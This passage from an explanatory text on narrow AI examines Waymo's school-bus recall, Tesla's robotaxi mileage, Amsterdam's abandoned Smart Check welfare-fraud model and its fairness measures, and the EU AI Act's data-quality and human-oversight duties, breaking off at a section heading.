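American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses too soon after stopping for them.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's cars already moved out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. As a result, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

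The software had two sensible rules, to wait for a school bus and to avoid obstructing one. The rules had conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one. Waymo's engineers had to decide which rule should come first, and their fix gave priority to waiting for the bus.

Waymo's system-level monitoring picked up the first known case of the problem on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent. The company finished installing new software on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. By then its cars had received 12 citations linked to the fault. No collisions had occurred, so the fault does not appear in the injury statistics. Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December.

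But by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the fix, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. The car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, with human drivers, also passed the bus.

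The agent overturned a correct decision. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. The cause may have been a poor picture, haste or inattention.

The case also shows a weakness in the distinction between advice and control, because the agent's answer determined what the car did even though the agent never touched the steering. Senator Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The claim is more plausible when the car can check the advice with its own sensors. If an agent suggests a path through a cyclist, the sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can reject the path. But if the car requests help because its software can't reliably tell whether a bus has its signals on, the software has no equally good way to check the reply.

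It could still weigh the reply against its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A 16% chance of passing an active school bus is far too high when the alternative is to wait a little longer. A cautiously designed system would query a second agent or stay put until the bus moved, which would be much more useful than retraining or dismissing the first agent. Waymo told Markey that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. That may be sensible, but if the company did nothing more, it would be a good example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

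The role of training data is less clear. The recall report cites a change in the prediction method as the cause and doesn't mention missing or mislabelled examples. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo met the school district in December to review the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests the company wanted better examples of bus lights, and the question sent to Michigan shows that recognising them was still sometimes difficult. Neither fact establishes that poor training data caused the violations.

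In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The safety researcher Philip Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. That seems right, but the period after the fix was much longer than the eight weeks before it, so the larger count doesn't show whether incidents became more or less frequent. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

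### How rare events enter the training data

A large fleet encounters rare events much sooner than any one driver. If something happens once in ten million miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 830 years. A fleet that covers four million miles a week would encounter it about every two and a half weeks.

The cars record their sensor data, and engineers search these logs for unusual moments, such as hard braking, near misses and requests for remote help. They can label these recordings with what was really there and add them to the training data. They can also keep some back as tests that every later software release has to pass.

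Engineers use simulation to turn one recording into many test scenes. They rebuild the original scene in software and vary it, for example by making the bus arrive sooner, hiding a child behind a parked van or adding rain. They then run the driving software through each version and count its mistakes. This lets them test the software in situations that would be too dangerous to stage on a road.

Developers can also test their software on reconstructions of real crashes involving other drivers. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software driving the vehicles involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the vehicle that had to respond. These results are impressive, but they depend on assumptions about what the other driver would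 have done once the simulated car behaved differently.

A simulation also tests only the situations that its designers or its scene-generating software include. Uber could have simulated thousands of pedestrians at marked crossings without discovering how its software would handle someone crossing elsewhere. Simulating one car at a dark traffic light, however often, would not have revealed the queue in San Francisco either. To find that problem, Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet together with the staff who responded to the cars' requests.

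### Tesla's shorter record

Tesla started with software that an owner must supervise, and has been removing the supervisor in stages. Its taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these employees by August 2026. On 3 September, the company announced that it had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

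In early December Tesla announced a total of ten million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it did not specify whether this included miles with a supervisor on board. Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. According to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, Tesla's taxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationally.

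Tesla's taxis have driven too few miles to show how they compare with human drivers on serious injuries. Waymo uses a human rate of 0.17 serious crashes per million miles for Austin, which would average 1.7 crashes over ten million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about an 18% chance of driving that distance without a serious crash. If only one million of those miles were unsupervised, the chance of no serious crash in them would be about 84%, so a perfect record would be almost no evidence that the taxis are safer than human drivers.

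## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: an ethical framework put to the test

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model to detect welfare fraud. The city took unusual care to make it fair, but abandoned it in 2023 after a short pilot. It had trained the model on people's judgments about which welfare applications deserved an investigation, which is partly a matter of opinion.

Amsterdam hoped to avoid the failures of other Dutch systems. The national tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks, with nationality as one of the risk factors, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines*. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over this in 2021. Those figures come from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create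 Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newspaper *Trouw* and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. It is still unclear how much the algorithm contributed to the false accusations.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and selected roughly the top 1,000 each year for investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and found that its 315 inputs included age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If random checks found a problem in 20 of 100 cases, checking the people the model selected would find about 30. The code included a test for whether the model singled out particular groups, but the city confirmed that it never used the test.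 It suspended the model after other internal checks found bias.

### What Amsterdam built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can refer a doubtful one to the investigations department. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, sometimes unannounced. Payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

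The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of its investigations. One internal document projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check is an "explainable boosting machine". This type of model learns how much each feature of an application should raise or lower the risk score, then adds up the contributions, so staff can see why an applicant scored highly. Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

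A high score alone could not lead to a refusal. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, describes case-by-case review by three employees. One checked whether a flagged application warranted an investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff to avoid automation bias.

### Responsible AI guidelines in practice

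"Responsible AI" is a common name for the kind of ethical framework that Amsterdam adopted. The city did nearly everything that such guidelines recommend:

- It left gender, nationality and age out of the model's features, along with postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.
- It tested the model for bias, and measured its caseworkers' bias for comparison, which public bodies rarely do.
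- It carried out privacy and human rights assessments.
- It consulted the accountancy firm Deloitte, privacy bodies and researchers at the University of Amsterdam.
- It tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, before using it on live ones.
- It registered the model publicly and gave several versions to journalists.

The city's staff also knew that leaving out sensitive features was not enough to prevent bias. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) gives the example of a school whose admissions model rejects nearly all foreign applicants. The school removes nationality from the model, but the results stay the same because postal codes are closely related to nationality. The handbook calls structural bias primarily a social issue and secondarily a technical one.

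The strongest opposition came from the people the model would score. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the project in the autumn of 2021 and told the city to stop it in March 2022. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections: some variables, such as year of birth, were discriminatory; the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities; and its use of algorithms lacked transparency and democratic control. According to the council's letter, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

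That last figure is a good argument against a fraud model, since a low base rate produces many false flags. It is a weaker argument against Smart Check, which also looked for honest mistakes that are presumably more common than fraud. The city responded by removing age and cutting the number of variables, but it continued the project. The council could only advise, and the elected city council had little more say at this stage because officials told its members about the pilot only in the month they planned to start it.

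### Training data from past investigations

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff interpreted this label subjectively. As with sepsis, the labels partly recorded professionals' judgments, but here no laboratory test could be used to check them. Sennay Ghebreab, a researcher the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group committed more fraud.

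The training cases were also unrepresentative. More than 50% were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The data covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate, so the model learned nothing from applicants nobody had doubted, who were the great majority of the people it would have to score.

The city could have reduced this distribution shift by fully investigating a random sample of applications. But most of the people in the sample would have done nothing wrong, and the city would have been investigating them just to improve its data. It would still have had to define "investigation-worthy."

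### Four measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness. Many compare how often a model flags people in different groups, or how often it is wrong about them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four such measures for the first version of Smart Check. In the table, "innocent" applicants are those whose applications did not warrant an investigation.

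| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong among the flagged (false discovery rate) | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged among all (false positive share) | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged among the innocent (false positive rate) | wrongly flagged ÷ innocent applicants | 25.86% | 43.88% |

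The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures. An innocent non-Dutch applicant, for example, had a 44% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant. But the model was unfair to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that needless investigations are harmful and that each group as a whole should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of the model's efficiency that did not adequately account for the harm done to vulnerable groups.

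The published figures also reveal the base rates. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 137, and these made up 25.86% of the innocent ones. The number of innocent applicants was therefore:

137 ÷ 0.2586 ≈ 530

The other 470 warranted an investigation, so the base rate was 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, the same calculation gives about 403 innocent people (177 ÷ 0.4388) and a base rate of 60%.

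These rates are too high to describe ordinary applicants, and the gap between them may come from how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that non-Dutch people in Amsterdam make more errors on their applications. The city found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those cases would have turned out to be worth investigating, even if both groups made errors equally often.

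### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) showed that a risk rating that is equally reliable for two groups produces unequal errors if their base rates of reoffending differ. She was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated 45% of Black people and 23% of White people as high risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was correct about equally often for both groups. Both findings were accurate. The errors differed because 51% of Black defendants in the data went on to reoffend, compared with 39% of White defendants.

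The reason follows from counting people. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the positive predictive value, which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. Out of N people, the model correctly flags N × p × sensitivity. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of innocent people, N × (1 − p), gives:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

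If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same sensitivity, the last two terms are equal. The first term still differs when the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose Amsterdam had built a model that, in each group, found half of the investigation-worthy cases and was right about two flags in three. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 235 of the 470 investigation-worthy cases and about 118 innocent people. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 300 of the 600 investigation-worthy cases and 150 innocent people. Innocent Dutch applicants would have had a 22% chance of being flagged (118 of 530), and innocent non-Dutch applicants a 37.5% chance (150 of 400). However carefully the model was built, closing that gap would have made the groups unequal in either the share of cases found or the share of flags that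 were correct.

Suppose two groups have different base rates, both strictly between 0 and 1, and a model gives each person a yes or a no. If the model's positive predictive value is the same in both groups and also strictly between 0 and 1, its false positive rate and sensitivity cannot both be the same in the two groups. Chouldechova (2016) states these limits on the values in an earlier version of the paper. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes the two exceptions, which are equal base rates and a model that never wrongly flags anyone. Such a model need not be perfect, since it could still miss some cases.

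A city can equalise some measures by giving up others. In the simplest example, officials investigate one in ten applicants at random, so they check 10% of the innocent people in each group and find 10% of the problems in each. But at base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, 53% of the Dutch applicants they check will be innocent, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch ones.

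Amsterdam's chosen measure, the false positive share, could hide unequal risks to innocent applicants. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, which would have been fair by the city's definition. Because 53% of Dutch applicants were innocent, compared with 40% of non-Dutch applicants, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 53) and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37.5% chance (15 ÷ 40). The city's definition is reasonable if the aim is to share the burden of wrongful flags between groups, but an honest applicant would probably care more about this chance, known as the false positive rate.

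The theorem rules out complete equality, but a city that starts with a poor model may be able to shrink several gaps at once with better data or features. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the theorem when it argues that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

### Reweighting the training data

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Measured by false positive share, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

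The city's data scientists tried to correct the nationality bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some examples count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The data scientists could assign these weights:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
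|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 people × 0.83 = 50 | 40 people × 1.25 = 50 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 50%, so clues that mainly separate one nationality from another help the model much less during training. These numbers are invented, but the city raised and lowered the weights in this pattern.

On the test data, reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, as the city wanted. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. Flags against non-Dutch people had already been right more often, and one would expect this difference to widen if the model now flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, because the remaining flags would mostly be the clearer cases.

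Parents who cared for their children full-time were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because its bias tests did not cover parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, pointed out that a model could wrongly flag 10% of Dutch and 10% of non-Dutch applicants, yet wrongly flag 15% of non-Dutch women and 5% of non-Dutch men. Testing every such combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible because the groups get too small.

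The city had some warning that this might happen. In 2020, Joosje Goedhart completed a master's thesis at the City of Amsterdam on techniques of this kind. According to de Ree's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, she concluded that the techniques "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, but the city's overview gives April as the starting month.

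The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. The city had built it to reduce investigations, but it led to more of them, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

According to the city's more favourable overview on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and uses counts of the pilot's outcomes, but those counts have weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests themselves, and they could not fully reproduce some of the city's earlier results. In both accounts, the city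 could not rule out discrimination.

As in the experiment with biased hiring advice, the three people who handled a flagged application could not have found this bias by reviewing cases one at a time. It appeared only when the city compared totals for each group.

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in Amsterdam's government, stopped the project in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate.

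### Possible reasons for the failure

The cut-off score was probably too low. If a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was investigation-worthy in training data where half of all cases were, it would mean much less among ordinary applicants. Suppose that 7% of them warranted an investigation and that nothing else about the cases had changed. The odds at the cut-off would then be:

(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

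That is a chance of about 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, so the true base rate may have been different, but any large fall in the base rate has a similar effect. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would also have missed more errors. Nobody tested whether the model would then have done better than the caseworkers.

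Chance, unlike a low cut-off, might explain why the bias reversed. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, or 160 people. A 22% gap would then mean 88 women and 72 men, a difference of 16, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 12. A 22% gap would be hard to attribute to chance only if the model had wrongly flagged around a fifth of all applicants. The pilot was therefore probably too small to show whether the model discriminated against women.

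The reweighting may also have overcorrected. The data scientists had based the correction on a difference between nationalities in past investigations. If that difference came largely from caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate, it would have been smaller among all applicants, and a correction of the same size would have shifted wrong flags onto Dutch people. This would explain the reversal for nationality, but it explains the reversal for gender less well because the city had not tried to correct gender bias.

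The investigators' judgements may also have been biased. A flag counted as wrong only when the staff who checked it decided that the application had not warranted an investigation. If they gave Dutch applicants and women the benefit of the doubt more often, these groups would appear to receive more wrong flags, however the city selected cases. As in the pilot, more of the caseworkers' wrong flags had been against women and Dutch nationals. No evidence shows that Amsterdam's investigators were biased in this way, but the city could not have detected such bias from the pilot's results because it had no independent record of who was innocent.

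### Competing lessons

The ethical framework arguably worked. The city set conditions in advance, measured whether the model met them and stopped when it could not show that the model did. Around 1,600 people had gone through the system, compared with the tens of thousands harmed in the childcare benefits scandal. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is a modest price for avoiding another scandal, although city council member Elisabeth IJmker wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact people in person.

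Amsterdam's ethical framework was much better at detecting a bad model than at producing a good one. Its safeguards could show that the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, but they could not turn subjective labels from an unrepresentative set of cases into reliable data. This supports the claim that a narrow system depends on both its data and its ethical rules, and suggests that good rules cannot compensate for poor data.

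Stopping the model also didn't make the welfare office fair, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

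More recent evidence from the national benefits agency UWV shows that bias among staff may be serious. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis of 1,682 files from the agency's fraud unit. In the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of those in the files but received 74% of the fines, or about 3.6 times as many fines per person as people with Dutch surnames. The comparison doesn't show whether the two groups had committed similar offences, and the agency never did the further research that the analysis recommended. Still, a gap this large needs an explanation, and it weakens any assumption that replacing a model with people removes discrimination.

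Amnesty International goes much further, and in June 2026 it called for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. Its *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) extends this call to systems in which humans make the final decision. Its *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of fraud, so developers use substitutes such as past mistakes, which are biased against people whom officials already distrust. It adds that governments have published little evidence that these systems work.

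Amsterdam's experience supports much of this. The city had substituted "investigation-worthy" for fraud, and the model did no better than caseworkers. But Amnesty also claims that the data needed for accurate prediction will never exist, and one failed pilot with a badly chosen cut-off can't establish that. Much of Amnesty's criticism of data also applies to a caseworker's experience, which comes from the same past investigations. The argument for a ban is stronger if the alternative is random checks, which give every innocent applicant the same chance of an investigation. Random checks would find fewer errors per investigation than a model that worked well, so the city would have to decide how much it valued that equality.

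Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, takes a middle position. In a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, she concluded that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but can't determine whether it is justified or how it affects people. Equalising a number across groups may also fail to achieve its purpose, because developers can meet the same target in countless ways. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on her university's news site, Cursor, she said she still thinks such systems could work in some cases, but doing it properly is so expensive that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

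The benefit recipients had made a similar point from the start. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the duty to document every small change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. A fairer way of choosing whom to investigate would not have solved any of these problems. The city says national law limits what it can change and requires it to punish people who make mistakes.

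De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also have data problems, since the city knows least about people who have never contacted it. But a false flag would do much less harm, because someone not entitled to welfare would receive an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

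## The EU AI Act: oversight and data quality as legal duties

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias, while Rotterdam never ran the bias test in its code. The EU's AI Act will make such testing compulsory for systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes human oversight and data quality legal duties. As of December 2026, most of these duties don't yet apply because EU lawmakers postponed them in July.

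### From ethics guidelines to law

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had described all AI then in use as narrow, published voluntary ethics guidelines. They contained seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years later, and the Act's preamble refers to all seven.

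The guidelines described three degrees of oversight. A person "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs, and a person "in command" decides whether and when to use it at all. The group thought that being able to intervene in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. The Act doesn't use these labels, but it still allows the degree of oversight to vary.

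Other parts of the guidelines became much stricter in the Act. The guidelines ended with a checklist of questions for developers, such as whether their system had a stop button and whether staff might rely on the system too much. The Act now makes both points design requirements, and a company that ignores them will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The expert group lost most on participation and the environment, which the Act largely leaves to voluntary codes of conduct. The group wanted organisations to inform, consult and involve workers when they introduced AI. The Act requires employers only to inform them, although national law may require more. Consultation does not guarantee influence either, since Amsterdam consulted its benefit recipients and then went ahead against their advice.

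### Which systems count as high-risk

The duties on data and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways a system can qualify. One is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. Breast screening software generally qualifies this way.

The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system's class depends on its purpose, not on how narrow it is. The list covers police face recognition and probably a welfare model like Amsterdam's. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives CV-sorting software as an example. Weather forecasting is not on the list. Driverless cars come under separate vehicle laws, and the EU has not yet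 added equivalent requirements to those.

A provider (the company or body that develops a system) can exempt an Annex III system if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, but has to document it and register the system. The provider cannot exempt a system that profiles people.

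Adding a human reviewer does not take an AI system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task or improves finished work. Software that sorts school applications by grade level could qualify for an exemption, but software that scores or ranks people could not, even if a person makes the final decision. This rule is sensible because companies could otherwise avoid the duties by employing a token reviewer.

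The Commission was due to issue this guidance by 2 February 2026 but published the draft only in May. The Commission's companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) makes clear that such guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Article 10: the data

Article 10 covers the data that providers use for training and testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", as well as complete enough for the system's purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal had required data free of errors, which no hospital or welfare office could have supplied. The softer wording is realistic but leaves much open to legal dispute.

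Several of the detailed requirements address faults that have already caused trouble:

- Providers must examine their assumptions about what the data measure. Under this rule, Epic would have had to confront its use of hospital bills as evidence of sepsis, and Amsterdam its use of staff opinions as evidence that a case deserved investigation.
- They must take account of the place and setting where people will use the system, which matters when a company sells one model to hundreds of hospitals.
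- They must look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.
- They must identify gaps in the data and work out how to fill them.

A provider could do all this and still have an unreliable system. Article 10 obliges providers to consider questions about their data but leaves most of the answers to them. For example, it doesn't determine which of three definitions of sepsis is right, how many older patients make a data set "sufficiently representative", or which measure of fairness a city should choose.

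Testing for bias also requires sensitive data. A company can't easily tell whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows who belongs to one, and EU data protection law normally forbids it from processing that information. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use these systems, and to other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. The extension permits these organisations to test for bias but does not require them to.

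### Article 14: the people

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
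- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review each case. Oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so monitoring the system as a whole may be enough in some cases. This is why Vara can present its monitoring software, together with the people who set its limits, as the human oversight of mammograms that no radiologist reads. It is less clear how anyone could reverse a result that nobody looks at. But the article requires the ability to reverse results only "as appropriate and proportionate", so Vara's approach may still comply.

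Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names, and the duty concerning it is weak. Providers must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not change what overseers do. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but its customer decides how much time a recruiter has to review each applicant.

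The Act also sets no standard for how well oversight must work. Article 14 does not specify a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, or a maximum share of correct outputs that the reviewer may wrongly change. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that "effective" oversight remains difficult to define and will be complex to test for. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists, but would need a method such as planting errors to find out whether anyone would press it at the right moment.

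### The two-person check for biometric matches

Under Article 14, an organisation using a system that identifies people at a distance, such as face recognition, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second check helps much less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts 30% of false matches. If two checkers erred independently, both would accept only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose a quarter of false matches are such close lookalikes that everyone accepts them. A checker who accepts 30% overall must then accept about 6.7% of the others, and the share that gets past both checkers is:

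0.25 + 0.75 × 0.067² ≈ 0.25

The second person would reduce wrongly accepted matches only from 30% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem occurred in Robert Williams's case.

EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The police might then need only one person to confirm a match before they question a suspect, while a shop could need two before it bans a customer.

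The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out a separate rule for police searches of recorded footage. Police may not take a decision that has harmful legal effects on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. They must also get authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours, unless they are identifying a suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the crime. A search like the one for Detroit's watch thief might well fall under that exception. The word "solely" also leaves open whether a photo lineup counts as further evidence. Detroit's settlement is stricter because it requires officers to have independent evidence before they hold a lineup.

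### Article 26: the organisation that uses the system

Organisations that use an AI system, such as hospitals, cities and employers, are "deployers" under the Act. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

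The deployer must also make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act uses "input data" only for what a system receives in use, and the provider is responsible for the training data. This division is reasonable, but a fault can come from a mismatch between the two kinds of data, as when ECMWF's improved weather analysis no longer matched AIFS's training data. ECMWF could see both sets of data because it ran both systems, but a hospital that buys its software usually can't see the training data.

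Many deployers seem unprepared for this role. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a common belief that compliance is "the vendor's job". Its author, who advises deployers, repeatedly finds the same gaps in their evidence. This is one consultant's experience, not a survey, but a missing record would be serious under a law that relies so heavily on them.

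### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

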